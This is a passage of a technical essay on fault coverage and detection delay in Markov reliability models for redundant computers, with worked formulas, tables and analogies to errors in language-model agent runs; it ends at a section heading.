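# Imperfect fault coverage and detection delay in Markov reliability models, from redundant computers to language-model agents

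## Faults, detection and the models used to predict reliability

Fault coverage is the probability that a system recovers from a fault, given that the fault has occurred. Engineers use it to predict the lifetime of a fault-tolerant computer, one that keeps working correctly after a part breaks. Even a computer with three good spares can fail at its first fault, because the system has to detect the broken part, take it out of service and replace it with a good one, and any of those steps can go wrong.

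*Dependable Computing*, by Parhami, traces the field to the late 1960s, when space and military programmes needed computers that ran longer and more safely than conventional design allowed. Johnson's *An Introduction to the Design and Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* gives typical requirements for the probability that a system keeps working, which are 0.95 over ten years for an unmanned spacecraft and 0.9999999 over three hours for a computer on which lives depend. Nobody can confirm a probability as high as the second by running the machine and waiting, so engineers calculate it from a model. Parhami points out that to check a failure probability of one in a billion, they would have to build and test many millions of copies.

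### Fault, error and failure

Reliability calculations must distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are near synonyms in everyday speech. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

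Suppose one cell in a flight computer's memory is stuck at 1. The broken cell is a fault. The fault is dormant as long as programs store only 1s there, because the data are correct. When a program stores a 0 there, the cell still holds a 1, and the resulting wrong number is an error. If that number is the altitude and the display shows it to the pilot, the computer has failed. Many errors never reach the user, for example because a program overwrites the wrong number before anything uses it.

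The same terms apply to a language-model agent. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues the text it receives. An agent combines a language model with software that can act. The model's output specifies an action, such as a command to run or a file to edit. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input before the next one. Each pass through this loop is a step, and the ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run is its trajectory.

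Suppose an agent runs a command to move into a project's test folder. The software around the model starts every command in the main folder, so the move doesn't carry over to later commands, and the agent gets no error message. It continues as if it were in the test folder, but writes and deletes files in the main one. The fault is the command that silently failed. The error is the mismatch between where later commands should run and where they do run, along with every file misplaced or lost as a result. The failure occurs when the user receives a damaged project.

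One could fairly object that the real fault was the software's design, or that the agent did not check where it was, and the definition allows for this. In an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell observe that one can ask for the cause of a cause without end, and that the concept of a fault exists to stop this regress. An analyst has to choose where to stop and then keep to that choice. Johnson defines a fault more narrowly, as a physical defect or flaw in a hardware or software component, which is harder to apply to an agent's bad assumption.

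An error that is present but not yet detected is a latent error. The detection delay is the time from the start of an error to its detection, which for an agent can be counted in steps. Johnson's "error latency", a term from the older literature, is instead the time from the error to the resulting failure, whether or not anything is detected in between. An error can be repaired only if it is detected within the recovery window, the period after the error begins during which repair is still possible. If the agent lists the folder's contents two steps after the silent failure and sees the wrong names, it can move a misplaced file back. If it has already deleted the only copy of a file, listing the contents comes too late to recover it.

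### Why a spare needs a detector

Redundancy means having more than normal operation requires. The surplus may be hardware, extra bits that reveal a corrupted number, extra time to repeat a computation, or extra code that checks whether a result is plausible. In the simplest hardware arrangement, one computer runs and a second stands by. If the first starts to produce wrong sums and nothing checks them, the standby stays idle, though it works, and the wrong sums go out to the user just as they would without a spare.

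After detecting a fault, the system must locate the faulty unit, contain the damage, and return to an operating state. Avižienis and colleagues describe several ways to make that return. Rollback restores a state saved before the error occurred. Rollforward moves the system to a new state free of detected errors. Compensation uses redundancy already in the data to work out the correct value. An agent that restores a saved copy of its files is performing a rollback, which is possible only if somebody saved a copy before the error occurred.

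In triple modular redundancy, three units do the same computation and a voter passes on the majority result, so a single faulty unit does no harm even if the fault goes undetected. But the system has then lost its protection, and the next fault can defeat the vote. Avižienis and colleagues explain that practical voting systems therefore generally include error detection as well.

Detectors can also fail. Johnson treats this as the old problem of checking the checker, because a faulty comparator can miss a real error or raise a false alarm. In principle, only a second fault should stop service in a system with duplicated equipment. Arnold (1973), at Bell Telephone Laboratories, noted that in practice repairable systems of this kind generally have some critical single faults that stop service, and that even a small number of these may severely reduce the mean time to failure of an otherwise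 highly reliable system.

### One unit, two states

The mathematics is easiest to see with a single unit and no spare. Put a large number of identical units into service together. The reliability R(t) is the fraction still working at time t or, for any one unit, the probability that it has worked without interruption up to then. The failure rate is the fraction of the survivors that fail per unit of time:

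failure rate = −(dR/dt) / R(t)

For electronic parts this rate is high at first, while the badly made ones fail, and rises again at the end as the rest wear out. In the long middle period it is roughly constant. Call the constant L. The equation then has the solution

R(t) = exp(−Lt)

and the mean time to failure, which is the area under the curve of R(t), is 1/L. A unit with L = 0.0001 per hour has a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours. Its chance of getting through a ten-hour flight is about 0.999. Its chance of reaching the 10,000 hours is only about 0.37, since a few long-lived units pull up the mean.

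A Markov chain gives the same answer by a route that extends to larger systems. The unit is in one of two states, working or failed. In a short interval dt it passes from working to failed with probability L dt, so the probability p(t) that it is working satisfies

p(t + dt) = (1 − L dt) p(t)

As dt shrinks, this becomes dp/dt = −Lp, and the exponential follows. The failed state is called absorbing because no transition leads out of it. If a repair crew could return the unit to service, the failed state would no longer be absorbing, and p(t) would measure availability (the probability that the unit is working at time t) instead of reliability (the probability that it has worked without failure up to time t).

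In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one, so a unit that has run for 5,000 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. This is false of cars, but it is a decent approximation for electronics in the middle of their life.

With several units, the states are the combinations of working and failed ones. For triple modular redundancy with a perfect voter, Johnson reduces these to three: all units working, one failed, and system failed. The first transition has rate 3L, because any of three units may fail, and the second has rate 2L. The reliability is R(t) = 3 exp(−2Lt) − 2 exp(−3Lt). With the same units as before, the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight drops from about one in a thousand to about three in a million. Yet the mean time to failure also drops, to 5/(6L), or about 8,300 hours, because the system needs both remaining units after the first failure.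 Which design is better depends on how long it has to run without repair, and choosing by the mean alone would give the less reliable design for the flight.

### Steps in place of hours

The natural unit of time for an agent is the step, because each action can introduce a fault and each observation can reveal an earlier one. Minutes are less suitable because a compilation may take twenty minutes and count as one action, and a busy server can double the duration of a run without changing any of its steps.

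If every step has the same small probability q of a fault, the probability of n steps without one is (1 − q)^n, which is close to exp(−qn). This has the same form as the reliability of a single unit, exp(−Lt), with q in place of L and n in place of t. At q = 0.01, an agent completes a hundred steps without a fault about 37 per cent of the time.

That formula makes two assumptions that hold less well for agents than for memory chips. An agent's steps differ in risk, since deleting a folder is more hazardous than listing one, so a constant q is at best an average. The model's input also normally contains much of the earlier trajectory, so the next action can depend on far more than the latest observation. An analyst can still use a Markov chain, but its states have to include whatever matters from the past, for example by separating "working with a latent error" from "working". Whether a few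 such states are enough needs to be tested against real trajectories.

### Delays with a memory

As Bobbio (1990) explains in *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, a continuous-time Markov chain with fixed rates also requires all random times to follow exponential distributions. This assumption may be adequate for the time until a part fails, but it is often wrong for the time until a fault is detected.

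A computer that checks its stored data every ten minutes and always finds any error has a detection delay of zero to ten minutes. The mean is five minutes if errors are equally likely to begin at any moment between checks. An error that has gone undetected for nine minutes will be found within one more. An exponential delay with the same mean is memoryless, so after nine minutes the expected remaining delay would still be five minutes. About 13.5 per cent of errors would remain undetected after ten minutes. If data could not be repaired after ten minutes, a Markov model using this exponential delay would predict losses that never occur in this computer.

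A semi-Markov process removes the restriction by letting the time spent in each state follow any distribution. What happens next may depend on how long the system has been in its current state, but not on its history before entering that state. Agents are likely to need this flexibility as well, because an agent in the wrong folder may find out at the next listing or, if nothing later displays the folder's name, continue for dozens of steps. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) developed Markov and semi-Markov models, among others, for computing coverage.

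### Where coverage came from

Coverage is some twenty years older than that work. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider were modelling self-repairing computers at IBM. According to Bobbio, their basic design had standby spares and a mechanism for inserting one after a fault, and they expressed the effect of the whole recovery strategy as a single parameter, the coverage factor. Avižienis and colleagues call the introduction of this concept "the major event" in reliability modelling.

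The usual date is 1969, when the three men published *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems*, but that may be slightly late. *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, a 1979 NASA survey by Bavuso, credits work by Roth and others from 1967. Carter's memoir, *Experiences in Fault Tolerant Computing, 1947 – 1971*, lists a 1967 report by Roth, Bouricius, Carter and Schneider on a self-repairing computer. Bavuso probably meant this report, in which case the credit would still go to much the same group.

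As Johnson gives their definition, coverage is the conditional probability that the system recovers, given that a fault exists:

c = P(system recovers | a fault has occurred)

Bobbio describes coverage differently, as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage. "Failure" here must mean the failure of a part, because a system that survives has not itself failed.

Bavuso divides fault handling into three successive steps: detecting the fault, isolating it to a replaceable unit, and recovering from it. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100, given that the one before it succeeded, the coverage c is about 0.97. A designer who quotes the 99 per cent for detection as "the coverage" overstates it. Johnson warns about this ambiguity, and adds that a coverage of 0.9 means nothing unless one specifies which types of fault it refers to.

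Even a lone unit shows what c does in a model. Johnson splits the transition out of the working state in two. At rate cL the unit fails but the system handles the fault correctly and shuts down safely; at rate (1 − c)L it fails unsafely, perhaps by continuing to send out wrong results. Both end states are absorbing. The probability of not being in the unsafe one is

S(t) = c + (1 − c) exp(−Lt)

which starts at 1 and falls towards c. With c = 0.95, one unit in twenty eventually fails unsafely, however small L is; a lower failure rate only postpones it. Coverage adds nothing to this unit's working life, because there is no spare to take over. Give it one, and the covered transition leads to a state in which the system still works, so that c begins to govern how long the service lasts.

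## Adding the coverage factor to a model of redundant units

A model of redundancy can start with two identical units that run side by side, each with failure rate L and each able to do the whole job alone. For example, one web server answers requests while another runs ready to take over, which engineers call a hot standby. Ideally the service continues as long as either server works. But *Imperfect Fault Coverage*, a chapter of the textbook *Dynamic System Reliability*, explains that an uncovered fault, one that the system misses or mishandles, can spread and bring down the whole system even though a good unit remains.

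### The two-unit chain

The Markov chain has three states: both units working, one unit working, and system failed. The first failure occurs at rate 2L because either unit may fail. The coverage factor c splits this rate between the other two states. The system handles the fault and continues on one unit at rate 2Lc, or fails immediately at rate 2L(1 − c). If it continues, the remaining unit fails at rate L, and the system fails with it. Coverage does not affect this last transition because there is no other unit to switch to.

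Let p2 and p1 be the probabilities that two units or one unit are working at time t. They satisfy

dp2/dt = −2L p2

dp1/dt = 2Lc p2 − L p1

With both units working at the start, the first equation gives p2 = exp(−2Lt). Multiplying the second by exp(Lt) turns it into

d/dt [exp(Lt) p1] = 2Lc exp(−Lt)

and integrating from zero gives p1 = 2c [exp(−Lt) − exp(−2Lt)]. The reliability is the sum of p2 and p1:

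R(t) = 2c exp(−Lt) + (1 − 2c) exp(−2Lt)

For c = 1 this becomes 2 exp(−Lt) − exp(−2Lt), the reliability of the ideal pair. Chalmers University of Technology's *Blackboard example, lecture 4* sets up the chain for that pair.

The result is easier to read as a probability of failure. Write q = 1 − exp(−Lt) for the chance that a given unit has failed by time t. Then

1 − R = q² + 2(1 − c) q(1 − q)

The first term is the probability that both units have failed. The second is the probability that exactly one has failed and the system did not handle the failure. For the previous section's unit on its ten-hour flight, Lt = 0.001. The pair's failure probability is then about 1.0 in a million at c = 1 and about 21 in a million at c = 0.99. In roughly 95 per cent of the failures at c = 0.99, one unit is still working.

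The two terms are about equal when 1 − c = Lt/2, which here means a coverage of 0.9995. Below that coverage, uncovered faults cause most of the failures. Their share is larger on a shorter flight, because the chance of losing both units is proportional to the square of the time, while the chance of one uncovered fault is proportional to the time itself. In design terms, according to Wu's *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, poor coverage creates single points of failure, and these dominate early in the life of a system built from good parts.

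The mean time to failure barely reflects this. Without repair, it is (1 + 2c)/(2L), which gives 15,000 hours at c = 1 and 14,900 hours at c = 0.99. Lowering c from 1 to 0.99 therefore reduces the mean by less than one per cent but makes failure during the flight 21 times as likely.

When c = 1/2, R(t) reduces to exp(−Lt), the reliability of a single unit. When c is below 1/2, the pair is less reliable than a single unit at every time t > 0, because two working units suffer faults at twice the rate of one and the system fails to recover from most of those faults.

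### A spare that waits

A cold standby is switched off until the system needs it. Karlsson (2012), in *Markov chain models*, assumes that such a spare cannot fail while it waits, so the first failure comes at rate L instead of 2L. The same method of solution gives

R(t) = (1 + cLt) exp(−Lt)

with a mean time to failure of (1 + c)/L. At Lt = 0.001 the chance of failure is about 0.5 in a million with perfect coverage and 10.5 in a million at c = 0.99. Both figures are half those of the hot pair, and the ratio between them is again about 21. But a cold spare with no coverage at all leaves the system exactly as reliable as a single unit, never less, because while idle it cannot cause a fault of its own. Real spares do deteriorate on the shelf, and Karlsson goes on to a model in which the idle unit has a failure rate of its own.

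One could object to the hot-standby chain that it punishes faults in the wrong unit. Why should a fault in the standby server stop the primary? Malaiya (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Computing*, analyses a primary and a backup with reliabilities R1 and R2. If an uncovered fault in the backup does no harm while the primary works, the system survives when the primary works, or when it fails, the switch succeeds and the backup works:

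R = R1 + c(1 − R1)R2

For the same flight and c = 0.99, this gives a failure probability of about 11 in a million, compared with 21 in a million from the chain. The right figure depends on how the units are connected. If two machines write to the same database or drive the same bus, each can corrupt what the other depends on, so the chain's figure applies. The lower figure applies when the backup is isolated, because its failure then matters only if the backup is needed. An analyst who doesn't know how well the units are isolated should use the higher figure.

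### Repair, and the limit that coverage sets

Now let a repair crew return a failed unit to service at rate m while the other unit carries on. The chain gains one transition, from the one-unit state back to the two-unit state. Let T2 and T1 be the mean times to system failure starting from those states. With both units working, the first failure takes 1/(2L) on average to arrive, and the system survives it with probability c. With one unit working, the next event is either a repair or a second failure. It takes 1/(L + m) on average to arrive, and it is a repair with probability m/(L + m). Hence

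T2 = 1/(2L) + c T1

T1 = 1/(L + m) + [m/(L + m)] T2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the mean time to failure of a new system:

T2 = (L + m + 2Lc) / (2L(L + m(1 − c)))

With L = 0.0001 per hour, as before, and m = 0.1 per hour (an average repair time of ten hours), the mean time to failure under perfect coverage is about 5.0 million hours, more than three hundred times the figure without repair. If one fault in a hundred is not covered (c = 0.99), the mean time to failure falls by about nine-tenths, to about 456,000 hours.

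Faster repair recovers little of the loss. As m grows without limit, T2 approaches

1/(2L(1 − c))

which is 500,000 hours in this example. The limit has a simple reading. First failures arrive every 5,000 hours on average, and on average the hundredth of them is the uncovered one. A crew can restore the spare as fast as it likes between failures, but it has no influence on whether the system gets through the moment of switching. Doubling the speed of repair raises the mean from 456,000 to 477,000 hours. Halving the share of uncovered faults, to c = 0.995, raises it to about 836,000. If coverage were perfect, the order would be reversed, because there doubling the speed of repair would double the mean and coverage would have nothing left to give.

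(The limit is a ceiling only when c exceeds one half. Below that, the mean time to failure falls as repair gets faster, because each repair returns the system to a pair that is worse than a single unit.)

*Active Redundant Systems*, a page of a PTC software manual, gives the example of a repairable pair of units, each with a mean life of 1,000 hours and a mean repair time of half an hour. The pair would last an average of 1,500 hours without repair and a million hours with it. The manual calls this an ideal theoretical situation because it requires an alarm whenever a unit fails. With c = 0.99, the formula above gives a mean life of a little under 48,000 hours for the same equipment.

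Readers who take a formula from a textbook table may make this assumption without noticing. In *Reliability and Availability of Repairable Systems*, Birolini (2010) states it explicitly for his standard models, in which every failure of a redundant part is detected immediately and fault coverage and switching are ideal. He treats incomplete coverage separately, by example. The chain's exponential repair time is another weak assumption, but Birolini notes that the shape of the repair-time distribution has little influence on the mean time to failure as long as repairs are short compared with the time between failures. This should also hold for imperfect coverage, because repair enters the calculation only through the chance that a second failure occurs before the repair is finished.

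In the repaired pair, 1 − c is the share of first faults that Arnold would call critical. Arnold also found that imperfect coverage could greatly increase expected downtime, which matters more in telephone systems than in aircraft. If every outage in the example above lasted ten hours, a million hours of operation would include about two hours of downtime with perfect coverage and about 22 hours with c = 0.99. In practice, outages can vary in length. After an uncovered fault, a working unit is still available, and a technician who knows which one it is can restore service in minutes, but finding out may take all night.

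### When another unit does harm

If two units are better than one, it seems natural to add a third and a fourth. Consider n units in parallel, without repair, any one of which can do the job. By the end of the mission each unit is in one of three conditions: it works, with probability 1 − q; it has failed and the system has handled the fault, with probability qc; or it has failed and the system has not handled it, with probability q(1 − c). The system survives if no unit is in the last condition and at least one unit works. If the units are independent, the chance that none has an uncovered fault is (1 − q(1 − c))^n. From this one must subtract the chance that all n have failed with their faults handled, which leaves no unit to do the work:

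R = (1 − q(1 − c))^n − (qc)^n

For n = 2 this agrees exactly with the two-unit chain without repair. The results for q = 0.1 and c = 0.95 follow.

| Units | Chance of at least one uncovered fault | Chance that all fail, every fault handled | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0950 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 0.981 |
| 3 | 0.0149 | 0.0009 | 0.984 |
| 4 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.980 |
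| 5 | 0.0248 | below 0.0001 | 0.975 |

Reliability is highest with three units. Each new unit cuts the chance of running out of working units by a factor of about ten, but adds half a percentage point to the chance of an uncovered fault. With three units, the chance of running out is already so small that a fourth adds more risk than it removes. Ten units would have a reliability of 0.951, below that of two, and 22 units would be less reliable than one.

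Comparing n units with n + 1 gives the exact condition for adding another. It pays only if

(qc)^n (1 − qc) > (1 − q(1 − c))^n q(1 − c)

When q is small and c is close to 1, this is roughly the condition that 1 − c be smaller than q^(n − 1). For a given c, more reliable units make the condition harder to meet, so extra units start to do harm at a smaller n. A third unit is worth adding only if the chance of mishandling a fault is smaller than the chance that a unit fails. This holds in the table, where 0.05 is less than 0.1. It does not hold on the ten-hour flight, where 1 − c is 0.01 and q is about 0.001, and a third unit would raise the probability of failure from 21 to 30 in a million.

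This agrees with *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (Myers, 2008), which studies systems that need k working units out of n. When each unit has its own fixed coverage and the components are fairly reliable, the best number of units is two over a wide range of realistic coverage values.

In *Optimal reliability of systems subject to imperfect fault-coverage*, Amari, Dugan and Misra (1999) had already worked out policies for maximising reliability in several layouts, including parallel units, combinations of series and parallel groups, and majority voting among 2k − 1 units. Their results also cover non-identical components and common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a power surge, disables several units together. The formula above ignores common-cause failures, which further reduce the value of a spare. Cost is another reason to stop adding units early.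 In *Optimal design of k-out-of-n:G subsystems subjected to imperfect fault-coverage*, Amari, Pham and Dill (2004) looked for the most cost-effective number of units in one subsystem while holding the redundancy of all the others fixed.

A designer can trust an optimum calculated in this way only as far as the value of c, which must be derived from the timing of detection and repair or measured by deliberately introducing faults. Popov and Strigini (2010) observe that engineers widely recognise how hard it is to assess symmetric systems, whose redundant components cannot be assumed to fail independently. In their view, the usual models of asymmetric systems, which rest on coverage factors, have not faced the same scrutiny. Their concern is fair, because in the table a c of 0.95 makes three units best while 0.90 makes two best by a very small margin, and few measurements could separate the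 two values beyond dispute for every type of fault that will occur in service.

### Coverage that changes as units fail

So far each unit has had the same c, however many others were still working. Reliability engineers call this element-level coverage. Myers recommends it where each component can be assigned a coverage level, which is natural if every unit has its own built-in test. For example, a power supply that monitors its own voltage is as likely to detect a fault when it is the only one of four still working as when all four are working.

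Assigning a coverage value to each unit poorly describes units that check one another. With three computers, two can outvote a faulty third. With two, a disagreement reveals a fault but not which computer has it. With one, no comparison is possible. Fault-level coverage instead assigns a value to the first fault, the second fault and so on. Myers considers it the right model wherever voting is the main means of choosing among redundant components.

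Wu gives such values from tests of a fault-tolerant flight control system. The system has groups of identical interface units between its computers and the actuators that move the control surfaces. The probability of handling the next fault is 0.992 with four units intact and 0.99 with three, when the system can use majority vote. It drops to 0.89 with two units, which the system can only compare, and to 0.75 with a single unit that monitors itself.

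For short missions Wu proves that the failure probability of such a group is close to

nLT(1 − c0)

where T is the length of the mission and c0 the coverage of the first fault. The approximation holds when c0 isn't too near 1. With L = 0.0001 per hour and a one-hour mission, 1 − c0 has to be much greater than 0.00018 in the four-unit group, and at 0.008 it is. Four units then fail with a probability of about 3.2 in a million. The same formula gives 3.0 in a million for three units and 22 in a million for two. The third unit earns its place mainly as a referee, by raising the coverage of the first fault from 0.89 to 0.99. The fourth raises it only from 0.99 to 0.992, which doesn't make up for one more unit that can fail.

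Wu found that going from four interface units to three slightly increased reliability in the complete flight control model. The difference is so small that a first-fault coverage of 0.993 instead of 0.992 would make the four-unit group the more reliable one, with a failure probability of 2.8 in a million. Wu acknowledges that coverage values of this kind generalise from rather small samples, so it is safer to conclude that the fourth unit did not improve reliability than that it reduced it.

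In the same aircraft, coverage mattered far more where the system had no identical copies to compare. To recognise a damaged control surface, the system must compare noisy measurements with an inexact mathematical model of the aircraft, and it may miss the damage, identify the wrong surface or react too slowly. Wu calculated that the probability of losing control was about one in ten billion if the system handled all such damage correctly, and about one in a million if it handled 85 per cent of it correctly.

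For fault-level coverage in general, Myers gives four as the best number of units, twice the number for element-level coverage. Myers writes that the optimal probability of failure "exceeds" that of element-level systems by several orders of magnitude, presumably meaning that it is lower by that much. Voting can handle early faults almost without fail, and it is left with only two units to compare after two others have failed, which is rare on a short mission. Wu's three-unit result is consistent with this because the best number depends on how fast coverage improves with each added voter, and in Wu's tests it hardly improved after the third.

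Whether an extra voter helps also depends on which failure it is meant to prevent. Flammini, Marrone and colleagues (2013), in *A new modeling approach to the safety evaluation of N-modular redundant computer systems*, describe railway control computers in which two out of three units must agree. If one unit disagrees, separate logic shuts it down, and the remaining two must then agree with each other. If they don't, the railway can stop the trains, an option that an aircraft does not have. The dangerous event is a wrong output that passes the vote, for example because two faulty units produce the same wrong answer. Three units contain three pairs that could do this, so the paper puts the rate of such events at three times that of a two-unit system, or about one in 690 billion hours compared with one in two trillion. The third unit keeps the trains running after a fault, and the added risk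 is well within what this railway can accept.

### Doing without the Markov chain

The formula for n parallel units required no differential equations. Larger systems without repair often don't need them either, although engineers once thought that imperfect coverage made them necessary. Doyle, Dugan and Patterson-Hine (1995), in *A combinatorial approach to modeling imperfect coverage*, start from a system's cut sets, the combinations of component failures that bring it down. They add cut sets for the uncovered failures, then rewrite all the cut sets as mutually exclusive events so that their probabilities can be added.

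For two parallel units A and B, the ordinary cut set is "A and B both fail". With imperfect coverage, the system fails in three cases: A has an uncovered fault, B has an uncovered fault, or both have covered faults. The first two can occur together, so the second becomes "B has an uncovered fault and A does not". With q = 0.1 and c = 0.95, the three probabilities are 0.005, 0.004975 and 0.009025. They sum to 0.019, which gives the reliability of 0.981 found above. In a large system the list of cases may be too long to complete, but Doyle and colleagues show that a partial list still gives bounds on the reliability.

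Bobbio notes that uncovered failures can be classed as a type of common-cause failure. They fit into this scheme because one event in one component removes every unit at once. *Reliability of systems subjected to imperfect fault coverage* (Levitin, Ng and colleagues, 2013) lists other tools that later authors have used for the same task: binary decision diagrams, which evaluate a system one component at a time along the branches of a graph, and universal generating functions, which track how much capacity each combination of units provides. The paper also adds performance-dependent coverage to the element-level and fault-level models, for systems whose ability to handle a fault varies with how well they are performing.

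A more recent refinement deals with components that become irrelevant when another component fails. Suppose a system has two parallel chains of components and one component in the first chain fails. The rest of that chain can do no useful work, but if it stays connected, an uncovered fault in it can still bring down the good chain. Isolating the irrelevant components removes this risk. In *Optimal redundancies of parallel–series systems in irrelevancy coverage model*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2022) study the best amount of redundancy when the system identifies and isolates these components as well as the failed one.

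These methods are quick because they ignore how the system reached its present state. When units can be repaired, that history matters, so analysts usually return to models with states. Flammini and colleagues combine the two, using a probabilistic network for failures and Markov chains for maintenance. The repaired pair needs the Markov chains because two failures an hour apart may stop the system, while the same failures a month apart are harmless if the crew has fixed the first unit in the meantime.

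## Calculating coverage from detection delay and the time left for repair

If the best number of units depends on whether coverage is 0.95 or 0.90, a designer needs a way to estimate coverage. Trivedi and Geist (1981), in *A Tutorial on the CARE III Approach to Reliability Modeling*, object that early reliability models treated coverage as a single known value. Detecting, isolating and recovering from a fault all take time, which varies from fault to fault. They propose calculating the coverage c from quantities that are easier to specify, such as the rate at which a test finds faults.

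The calculation needs two random times, both measured from the moment an error begins. Let D be the detection delay and W the recovery window. The system recovers if detection comes before the window closes:

c = P(D < W)

If the repair takes a while, D must extend to the end of the repair, because the window may close before then.

Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, in which two events are possible and only the first to happen counts. Butler and Johnson (1995), in *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe one such case as a race between the removal of a faulty processor and the failure of a second one. In an agent's run, the window for repair ends at lock-in, the point after which no recovery is observed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) measures it in steps, from the error that decided the outcome to lock-in.

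Write r(t) = P(W > t) for the chance that an error is still repairable at age t. It can only fall as the error gets older. If D and W are independent, an error that the system detects at age t has the chance r(t) of being repairable. Averaging over all delays, with f(t) as the probability density of D, gives

c = ∫ f(t) r(t) dt = E[r(D)]

This form also works when the window has no definite end. In that case, r(t) can be the probability that a repair begun at age t succeeds, and r(0) may be below 1 because some repairs fail even when they start immediately.

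### The standard cases

Suppose the window closes at a constant rate w, so that r(t) = exp(−wt), and detection comes at a constant rate d, so that f(t) = d exp(−dt). Then

c = ∫ d exp(−(d + w)t) dt = d/(d + w)

At every moment the odds of detection against closure are d to w, however long the error has already lasted. If detection instead always takes exactly the time t, then

c = exp(−wt)

If the mean window is 10 minutes and the mean delay is 5 minutes, w is 0.1 per minute and d is 0.2 per minute. Coverage is then 0.667 if the delay is exponentially distributed and 0.607 if it is constant.

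Trivedi and Geist derive a slightly richer version. Their model starts from a fault, which the system either detects at rate d or fails to detect before it produces an error, at rate w. The system then catches a fraction q of those errors before they spread, so that

c = (d + qw)/(d + w)

With q = 0.5 and the rates above, coverage rises from 0.667 to 0.833. The modeled fault may also be intermittent, with harmless periods in which it neither produces errors nor shows up in a test. These periods delay the first error or detection but leave c unchanged, because they interrupt both processes at once.

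Several detectors can run at the same time. Bavuso describes a NASA program that treated them as competing, each with some chance of finding a fault first. If two detectors work independently at 0.2 per minute each, their combined rate is 0.4 per minute and coverage rises to 0.8. A second detector that finds only what the first has found does not raise coverage, which is one reason Bavuso considers these competitive rates the hardest inputs to obtain.

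The two rates also do not come directly from averages in an incident log. At the rates above, the system would repair about 200 of 300 errors and lose about 100. The mean delay among the repaired errors would be 3.3 minutes instead of 5, because errors with long delays were more likely to be lost. The mean window among the lost errors would also be 3.3 minutes, instead of 10. Putting these two averages into the formula would give a coverage of 0.5. The correct method is to divide each count by the total time the 300 errors remained open, about 1,000 minutes, which gives 0.2 detections and 0.1 losses per minute. *Failure as a Process* annotates lock-in only in failed runs, so its windows are likely to be shorter than those of agents' errors in general.

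### The same mean delay, different coverage

The exponential delay gives higher coverage than a constant delay with the same mean because exp(−wt) falls steeply at first and then flattens out. For example, a system might detect two errors after 5 minutes each. Detecting one immediately instead would raise its chance of repair by 0.39, while detecting the other after 10 minutes would lower its chance by only 0.24. The mean delay would still be 5 minutes, but the average chance of repair would be higher.

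A curve with this shape is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives E[r(D)] ≥ r(E[D]). If the window is exponential with a mean of 10 minutes, a mean delay of 5 minutes therefore guarantees a coverage of at least 0.607. The mean delay sets no useful upper limit on coverage. If nine errors in ten are detected immediately and the tenth takes 50 minutes, the mean delay is still 5 minutes, but coverage is 0.901.

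The ranking can change when the window closes abruptly. The following table compares four delays, all with a mean of 5 minutes.

| Detection delay | Exponential window, mean 10 | Window of exactly 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 minutes | 0.607 | 1 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10, equally likely | 0.632 | 1 |
| Exponential | 0.667 | 0.865 |
| At once for nine in ten, 50 minutes for the rest | 0.901 | 0.900 |

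With the abrupt window, coverage depends only on the share of delays longer than 10 minutes, so the ten-minute checks described earlier (the second row) do better than an exponential delay. But a steady delay helps only while it is shorter than the window. If the mean delay were 15 minutes, coverage would be zero with a constant delay and 0.487 with an exponential one.

Long scientific computations have a window that ends in this way. The program saves a copy of its state, a checkpoint, at intervals of T and can keep only the k most recent ones. A corrupted number may go unnoticed while newer checkpoints, corrupted too, replace the last clean one. If the error began a time u after the last clean checkpoint, the window is kT − u, which lies between (k − 1)T and kT. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, use the shorter limit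 to bound the chance that detection comes too late:

P(too late) ≤ P(D ≥ (k − 1)T)

For an exponential delay, the right-hand side is exp(−d(k − 1)T). With a checkpoint every 10 minutes and a mean delay of 5 minutes, two checkpoints give a bound of 13.5 per cent and three give 1.8 per cent. Averaging over when the error begins lowers these figures to about 5.9 and 0.8 per cent. If the delay never exceeds T, two checkpoints are enough, as *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) points out.

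Aupy and colleagues also object to this kind of model because the program needs the time when the error began to choose a clean checkpoint, and a detector that finds a wrong number doesn't normally provide it. The program may therefore fail to recover even when the error is detected within the window. They propose instead verifying the data just before saving certain checkpoints, so that the program always has a clean one to go back to.

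### When the shape of the delay matters little

If almost every delay is much shorter than the window, exp(−wt) is close to 1 − wt over the range that matters, and

c ≈ 1 − w E[D]

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, expand coverage as a series for the case where a second fault closes the window for repair. The first term that involves the handling time depends only on its mean, and the shape of its distribution affects only later, usually smaller terms. With a mean delay of 0.1 minutes and a mean window of 10 minutes, coverage is 0.99005 if the delay is constant and 0.99010 if it is exponentially distributed.

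Arlat and Crouzet (1996), in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*, tested several delay models using data from injected faults. They found that the delay could greatly affect dependability, but that the shape of its distribution had only a minor effect in systems that eventually cover nearly all faults. They therefore recommend a simple exponential delay for such systems.

A short mean delay is not quite enough to justify the approximation. Suppose the system detects 999 errors in 1,000 immediately and takes 100 minutes to detect the last. The mean delay is again 0.1 minutes, but coverage is 0.999, whereas the approximation gives 0.99. The approximation is merely too pessimistic in this example, but an engineer who relied on it might spend money on detecting errors faster when the system already catches all but the rare slow one immediately.

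### Errors that leave no trace

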